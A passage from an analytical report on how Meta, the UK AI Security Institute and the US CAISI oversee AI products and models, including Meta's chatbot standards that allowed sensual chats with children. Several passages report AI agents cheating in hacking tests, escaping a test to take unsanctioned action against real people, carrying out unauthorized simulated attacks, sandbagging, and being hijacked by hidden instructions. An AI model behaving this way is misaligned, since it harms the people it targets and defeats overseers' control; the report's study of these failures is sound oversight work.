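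Most of the criticism came from current and former employees. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Other critics spoke anonymously, including a current employee close to the reviews who called the plan "fairly irresponsible". Reviewers have a personal interest in keeping human reviews, and Krieger left before the new system existed. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort if people checked it.

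Their description of the incentives is more persuasive than their predictions of harm, because the documents confirm who would make the decisions. Allyn and Bond's article appeared too early to show whether more harmful features reached users. Europe might eventually provide a comparison, because an internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. If harmful launches became more common elsewhere but not there, human review might explain the difference, but so might stricter European law.

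The law also limited what Meta could cut. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had made privacy reviews mandatory. Such a requirement does more to ensure that reviews happen than that they are thorough, because a company that must review every product can still choose a quicker method.

### The chatbot rules that several departments approved

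In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, reported that the rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information and, in some cases, make demeaning statements about racial groups.

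According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It is stronger evidence than most of what is known about either company's reviews because it doesn't rely on a former employee's memory or a company's description of itself.

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". If so, at least three departments approved a text that contradicted company policy, and nobody corrected it. That could happen if each department read only the parts of the 200-page document in its own area and trusted the others to check the rest.

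It is also possible that the approvers read the passages and accepted them. The rules drew a fairly precise line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of describing a child, which suggests that someone had thought about where to draw it. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so the approvers may have believed they were setting only a minimum, but the purpose of the rules was to set a safe minimum.

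On either explanation, the approval did nothing to protect children. Sign-off is therefore weak evidence of oversight without a record of what the approvers questioned and what changed as a result. Rejected drafts would have been much better evidence than the names of the departments or even the presence of an ethicist, which show little about how closely anyone looked.

The reports do not date the approval, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether dispersing the Responsible AI team contributed to it. The automation of product reviews cannot explain it either, because people approved these rules. The case shows that human review can also fail badly, which is a warning to critics of automation as well as to Meta.

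### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them in early August, shortly before the story appeared. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to release the new version.

Senator Edward Markey then charged in a letter that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. He had already written to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023. By Meta's account, the questions alone prompted the revision, but in both versions it followed outside scrutiny. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* also presents the new rules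 for teenagers as a response to criticism.

The new restrictions are a real change to the product if they work. They do not show that Meta's internal reviewers gained any power, because the company has not announced any change to who approves chatbot rules or how.

A 2026 trial might have revealed more about how Meta weighs risks to young people. On August 18, state attorneys general went to court in Oakland, California, over claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. Eight days later, Meta settled with about 50 states and territories for up to roughly $17 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify, so the public got no sworn account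 from Meta's chief executive comparable to Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.

The settlement does create a new form of oversight. The California Attorney General's office announced that an independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the terms, which include default time limits for teenagers, a block on overnight use and stronger age checks. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, and will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. Courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years.

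On paper, the auditor is much more independent than the teams Meta dispersed, because its reports go to officials Meta's managers cannot overrule. But it will only check compliance with a list of agreed protections, most of which concern teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, whereas the old teams could raise any risk they noticed in a product under development.

The auditor also cannot see material protected by attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with lawyers confidential. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge who approved the federal part of the deal raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. Legal staff were among those who approved the chatbot rules. If Meta's lawyers also help review the new teen protections, the auditor may be unable to see any objections they raise.

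## The UK institute's change from safety to security

The British government's AI institute is outside the companies whose models it examines, unlike the reviewers at Microsoft and Meta. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Its staff, published research and work on the danger of people losing control of AI all grew afterwards. Companies have strengthened safeguards because of its findings, but it has no power to make them.

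The government launched the institute in November 2023, at the first international AI Safety Summit. eWeek reported that its stated goal then was to "explore all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release.

### What ministers said would change

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The same press release nevertheless listed several changes, which Kyle (2025) explained ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee:

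- The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
- A new criminal misuse team would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.
- The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had made them openly available.
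- It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programs in Kyle's department would handle.

Kyle ended the letter by writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. The institute's new name might seem to exclude risks from the models. The letter did not mention the institute's budget or give the institute new legal powers.

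Many observers saw the new name as a retreat from safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* used the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

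The AI Now Institute, a US research group, was more concerned about the quality and independence of the testing. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defense, such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data. But Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear these systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

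The government's press release had given critics a reason to worry about this, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. A different government unit made the agreement, so it did not tie the institute to Anthropic directly, but the government had a reason not to embarrass a company it hoped would help the economy grow.

### Resources and output before and after

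The institute's own publications provide most of the evidence for a comparison. The AI Security Institute's blog lists its research, grants and agreements from February 2024 to October 2026, and a description of the organization that was online in mid-2026 gives its budget and staff. A summary the institute published in May 2024 covers its early cooperation with companies.

| | Before the renaming | Newest figures |
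|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | No comparable official figure found | £66 million |
| Technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 |
| Tests before release | Began by February 2024; published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with the US institute | Include an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |
| Blog posts | 23 in the year before | 33 in the year after |
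| Research grants | Up to £200,000 each, in a program opened in October 2024 | More than £15 million in total, plus partners' money |
| Companies' cooperation | Voluntary; Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work on safety tests | Still voluntary; further agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026 |

The institute clearly had more capacity in 2026 than in 2024, but the renaming may not be the reason. The May 2024 staff figure predates the February 2025 renaming by nine months, and the institute was already hiring quickly before the change, so some of the growth happened while it was still the Safety Institute. Without an earlier budget figure, we also can't tell whether £66 million was an increase.

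The number of models tested is harder to compare. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a total of more than 30 between November 2023 and December 2025. This includes tests from both before and after the renaming, and it does not separate models tested before release from those tested later. The institute doesn't publish everything it finds, so the number of published tests is a minimum.

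Blog posts are also a rough measure, but they show that the institute kept publishing after it took on a mission that sounds more secretive. It also kept giving away its testing software, including Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes use Inspect.

### Work on loss of control grew

The institute blogged more about alignment and about models that escape human control after the renaming than before it. Judging by titles and summaries, one of the 23 posts from the year before was mainly about these topics, compared with eight of the 33 from the year after. The one earlier post describes a plan to study how a developer could argue that a system is safe from loss of control. The increase suggests that "security" did not mean only hackers and terrorists, since that narrower focus should have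 reduced this work.

Those eight include a test of whether models can copy themselves without human help, and a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Several others are about "control" research, which looks for ways to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned. Another person might classify a few posts differently, but probably not enough to reverse the increase.

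After the change, the institute also funded safety research. In April 2025 it named the 20 recipients of its first large grant program, which was for "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the wider society in which people use AI. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment through a program called the Alignment Project. The £27 million total includes contributions from partners, so the British government spent less than that. But by then the institute was persuading others to pay for alignment research as well as doing its own.

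The trend continued through 2026. In April the institute published a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it described attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, and reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Alignment, control and autonomy are three of the seven research areas the institute gives as examples of its work.

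The new name probably did not cause this growth. As models became able to act alone for longer, loss of control became more urgent and easier to study, and the institute had three times as many researchers, so it could study more subjects. But the prediction that the institute would narrow its work to cyber threats was wrong.

### Topics dropped, renamed and added

Bias and free speech are the only topics that ministers clearly removed. Their removal seems to have affected little existing work, since none of the institute's blog posts from before the renaming was mainly about either. The larger loss was the option of taking them up later. The institute could have used its privileged access to unreleased models, which few other bodies have, to test those models for discrimination.

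Kyle's assurance that other programs would deal with bias also depended on a department that no longer exists. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* does not say who took over the fairness program Kyle named in his letter.

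The institute mostly just renamed its research on weapons and hacking. It had already tested models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities by May 2024, when these were still called "safety" topics. The criminal misuse team was new, and the institute has since published work on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The institute kept studying some social questions under other names after it was renamed. It has examined whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and whether they tell users what they want to hear. Its *Science* paper on persuasion appeared in December 2025, and a pilot study of AI's effect on workers' productivity followed in February 2026. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on both loss of control and effects on society. Its founding aim included misinformation as well as bias, so it cut less from its scope than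 the change from "safety" to "security" suggests.

The institute also kept working on an international report with "safety" in its title. It coordinated the first version of this scientific report on AI risks in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine of its staff in the secretariat.

### A second move, to the center of government

When Burnham broke up the science department, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Heloise Dunlop called the breakup a mistake. Dunlop argued that such changes take time and reduce productivity, and that the minister for AI now had responsibilities in two departments.

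Moving closer to the prime minister might give the institute more influence, but a new parent department might distract its managers. There is little public evidence of either so far. The institute has kept publishing at a steady pace, and in December its website still described it as part of the abolished department. Henry de Zoete had become its chief executive by then, so a change in its work over the next year could come from new leadership as easily as from the move.

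### The December 2026 test

On December 1, 2026, the institute published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

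| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results do not mean that a customer could do the same to a real company, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

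The test is good evidence that the institute can examine frontier models. It had the specialists to build a realistic network, the money to run long attacks repeatedly, and access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public could not yet use. The results also distinguished between models that a simpler test might have ranked equally. But de Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the network to resist AI for much longer. The institute spent five months on the test, and the two newest models passed it the first time it was used, so it can't measure how much better their successors are.

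The effect on OpenAI is less clear. The institute tested the model from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released it within about a week, and the results became public afterwards. They supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability, which the company had announced at launch. OpenAI may have used early results when it decided on safeguards, but neither organization has described a change that resulted from them.

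Despite its skill, the institute had an accident of its own. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It published an incident report, an account of new security measures on October 1, and an analysis of the model's behavior on October 23. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test in July, so this was the kind of problem the institute might otherwise have helped companies avoid. Its reports at least provide a public record of how it followed up.

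### Findings that changed safeguards

The best evidence that the institute affects outcomes comes from two company accounts published in September 2025, seven months after the renaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to create biological weapons. (CAISI is the renamed US institute.) Starting in May 2025, the British testers attacked prototypes of these safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The testers and OpenAI met about once a week while OpenAI prepared and released both products.

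The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, retrained the software that detects dangerous requests, and improved how it enforced its rules. It also fixed flaws that had allowed harmful material to pass without triggering a check. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Testers could still get around the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned.

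Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a deeper change. British and American testers examined several versions of the software that blocks attempts to get around Claude's restrictions, partly before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of their attacks was so general that Anthropic decided to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguard to remove the underlying weakness. Anthropic does not say which country's testers found the flaw, so the British institute's share of the credit is unknown.

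Both companies benefit from looking cooperative and chose which examples to publish. But they admitted that outsiders had found serious weaknesses in their products, and they described the repairs in enough detail to be believable. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorsed the accounts the next day. Few of the company teams and boards discussed so far have a public record connecting a finding so directly to a repair.

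Official sources suggest there are many more cases. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a member of Parliament in March, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the institute's testing had found a large number of weaknesses in models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the former science department's accounts, put the number found before release at "dozens". Neither figure shows how many the companies repaired. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but every system tested was still vulnerable.

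These cases also weaken part of Khlaaf's criticism, because months of repeated attacks on a safeguard are not superficial scrutiny. The testers needed close industry partnerships, through which OpenAI gave them its internal rules, the written reasoning of its monitoring software, and models without some of the usual restrictions. They would have lacked much of that access if they had been completely insulated from companies. But Khlaaf's concern about independence remains reasonable, since a company can end a voluntary partnership if the findings become too uncomfortable. The September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra shows that the institute will publish unfavorable results about a partner, though outsiders cannot tell what it has chosen not to publish.

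All the documented changes are to safeguards. There seems to be no public case in which the institute's findings delayed or stopped a release, whereas Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed several models. Companies might have quietly postponed a launch to fix a flaw the testers found. It may also be that no finding has been serious enough to justify a delay, or that companies have released models over the institute's objections.

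### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no power to make decisions about any model, and the renaming did not change that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, so the institute may not see a model before release or learn of an incident, and a company may not act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. Narayan's October appeal to developers not to release systems they could not control, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was not binding.

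The institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). US officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

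The request lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report on October 11 that the US administration had withdrawn it, and a day later the British government said the institute was testing the latest models. The early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that cooperation resumed. But for more than two weeks, the institute could not count on seeing the models it most needed to test, even though its staff, budget and mission had not changed, and keeping its old name would not have helped.

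The committee recommended that Parliament give the government a legal right to examine models and the power to restrict or halt their use. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government had already proposed part of this in October, in a clause of a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the government used such a law to secure access for the testers, the law would change the institute's position far more than the renaming did. The law might be hard to enforce, because most of the developers are in the United States and China, and the American government has already shown that it can tell its companies to wait.

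## The US AI Safety Institute's change into CAISI

On June 3, 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its AI institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued testing, although observers had expected it to turn from testing AI for dangers to promoting the industry. In May 2026, it announced agreements with three more developers. But when the US government began holding back models that summer, the known decisions came from the Commerce Department and the White House. No public record shows whether CAISI's tests influenced them.

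The Commerce Department had created the institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Like its British counterpart, the institute depended on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### What the mandate kept, dropped and added

The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He changed the institute's work less than its public description. CAISI staff would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models, write guidelines and help other agencies evaluate AI.

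Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Safety Institute had worked with allied governments to help companies compete on equal terms, so the international work continued with a different purpose.

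The new mandate omits some earlier aims, including watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. In March 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a focus on watermarking and on reducing the risks of models. The new mandate directs CAISI to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, "demonstrable" could exclude the danger of people losing control of AI. In practice, CAISI's staff published research on how AI agents cheat in tests. In late 2026 they issued guidance on handling incidents while training and testing models, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

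NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI in a March presentation. The first was to support the adoption of AI throughout the US economy, and the word "safety" appeared in none of them. Yet most of the slides about CAISI's work described tests of models. CAISI advertised adoption and competition while its staff kept looking for dangers, whereas one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's theory an organization that advertises safety and neglects it.

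In the fall of 2026, the administration renamed the center again because "super intelligence" had become the official term for AI. NIST's general page on AI, online since 2017 and last edited on September 30, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely matches Nextgov's account of the 2025 mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI", so in that respect the second renaming was purely cosmetic.

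### Staff, money and directors

The institute's worst moment seemed to come before either renaming. Kelly left on February 5, 2025, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) said the departure left the institute's direction under President Donald Trump open. Two weeks later, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs, and described the institute as "gutted". Lawfare put the planned dismissals at 497 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

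The collapse that the press predicted did not happen. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. Nobody has published how many people it lost that spring or how many it employs now, so its capacity may still have fallen. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, called the center "tiny" and reported further departures.

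Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI was poorly funded, but neither report gives its budget from before the renaming, so we can't tell from them whether the renaming reduced its funding.

The center's leadership was especially unstable in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the post after four days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that the White House pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration and had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) withdrew an earlier statement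 that Burns would leave CAISI altogether, so Burns may have stayed in another role.

Chris Fall succeeded Burns but resigned in July, three months after his selection. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though one report said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running NIST. A center with a part-time head can keep testing, but it has nobody of its own with the standing to argue against a cabinet secretary or the White House. Superalignment, OpenAI's former safety team, had a similar problem after Ilya Sutskever left.

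### More companies and more access

CAISI's access to models grew despite all this. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI also renegotiated the first two agreements.

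| | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Elizabeth Kelly, for about a year | Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall for three months, then an acting head |
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned in the August 2024 announcement | Provided for in the agreements |
| Interagency testing group | Founded in November 2024 | More than 10 agencies by May 2026 |
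| Published evaluations of named models | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with the British institute | Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Kimi K3 with the British institute |

The agreements allow fairly deep testing. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can find capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Companies also waive the terms of service that forbid attacks on their products, and they receive the results in confidence so they can fix weaknesses. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreement as a way to manage risks and build public trust.

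The interagency group TRAINS gives CAISI expertise it could hardly afford to hire. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The National Security Agency (NSA) took part through the Defense Department, and the Energy Department brought ten national laboratories. CAISI chairs the group and passes its findings to security agencies. NIST's March 2026 slides still listed only the founding members, so either the group grew to more than ten agencies recently or the higher number counts members differently.

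CAISI also developed its own methods, including tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent will read and obey them. Staff built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of artificial documents, and planted attacks in it. They published early results in January 2025, under the institute's old name. Later they built a system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the most successful ones, because fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts.

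### Mostly Chinese models in public

The public has seen few of these results, and almost none about American models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes the 2024 tests with Britain, but no separate evaluation of a named American model under the CAISI name. CAISI published evaluations of several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Such reports include American models mainly for comparison.

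CAISI has published favorable findings about a Chinese model, which it would have had little reason to do if its reports were only advertising for American companies. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the most capable openly downloadable one at its release in June. CAISI judged it about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model that was four months old. It also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

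The assessment also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop hacking tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. CAISI published both the good and the bad findings, so readers can weigh them against each other, but they cannot do this for the American models that CAISI tested before release.

In June 2026, the White House restricted publication further. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. CAISI would continue testing internally. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the pause.

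The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on July 17, more than five weeks after the reported order, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad. The AI Security Institute also published a joint assessment with CAISI in July, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in hacking skills. CAISI later assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and issued new guidelines. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. If it covered only American models, it mostly formalized CAISI's existing practice.

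### Why the testing survived

Staff continuity explains some of it. The people and partnerships that survived early 2025 had work under way, and nobody told them to drop it. In February 2025, the month Kelly left, the institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI that outlasted both renamings. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first product, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes, on a subject the government chose. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized a question as possibly dangerous.

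Demand from the security agencies better explains why CAISI gained three companies in 2026 and which subjects survived. Continuity cannot explain the gain, because CAISI had by then lost its director and possibly many of its staff. Hacking and biological and chemical weapons worry officials of both parties, and the agencies that deal with them already belonged to TRAINS. The watermarking work had no comparable sponsor. The administration also wanted to know how far behind China was. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told CAISI to evaluate American models for national security risks and Chinese models for, among other things, agreement with Communist Party talking points.

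More dangerous models probably determined when CAISI announced the three agreements. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the agreements followed within weeks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach and noted reports from the previous day that officials were considering approval of models before release. Still, NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflected the Action Plan, which came out nine months before the Mythos announcement. Officials may have started negotiating well before Mythos, and alarm about the model may only have helped them finish.

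The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI called publicly for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026. A voluntary tester that keeps results confidential is easier for a developer to accept than a regulator, so a company can sincerely want better testing and also hope that it will make legislation seem unnecessary. The best public evidence that this cooperation has improved a product is that Anthropic rebuilt a safeguard after British and American testers attacked it, though the British rather than the Americans may have found the flaw.

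### Who held back models in 2026

From June 2026, the US government intervened in several decisions about releasing models, and CAISI's part in them is mostly unknown.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted | CAISI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on early access to frontier models | The president, who gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | A role in the resulting framework, with no details |
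| June 12 | Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | The Commerce Department | Unknown |
| June 26 | Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Unknown |
| July 8 | Approval reported for a broad release of GPT-5.6 | "The Trump administration" | Unknown |
| October 4 | "Super Intelligence Force" announced | The president | No role reported |

The June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly set 90 days. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, and a legal analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licensing without authority from Congress.

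The office of Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) published a letter that sets out who received power under the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside these agencies and publish where possible.

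CAISI was not one of the three agencies, though the NSA and CISA both took part in CAISI's testing group. Some officials complained to The Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's mandate may have made it easier to give the work to another group, because it puts the center in charge only of unclassified evaluations. CAISI's agreements with companies allowed classified testing, but the order gave control of the new classified tests to others.

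Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government had substantial power over AI models even without a licensing law. On June 12, it placed Mythos and Fable under export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public access the same week it had released a public version with extra guardrails. The models returned on July 1.

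CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, so it could have supplied the evidence for this decision. There is no public account of it doing so. The department could also have relied on the NSA, on Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, or on a judgment by senior officials. Sharing a department made it easy for CAISI and the people who imposed the controls to consult each other, but it doesn't show that they did.

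Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and had limited the launch "at their request". OpenAI did not name the agency. The think tank argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

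These outcomes are stronger than any traceable to the British institute, which is not known to have delayed a release. But they came from political and legal power, and outsiders cannot tell how much testing contributed. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had done no preparation and hired none of the experts it needed, leaving an "almost vibes-based system" of approval. His remark is hard to reconcile with the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed. The government had experts, but it has not shown that the people making the decisions used their work.

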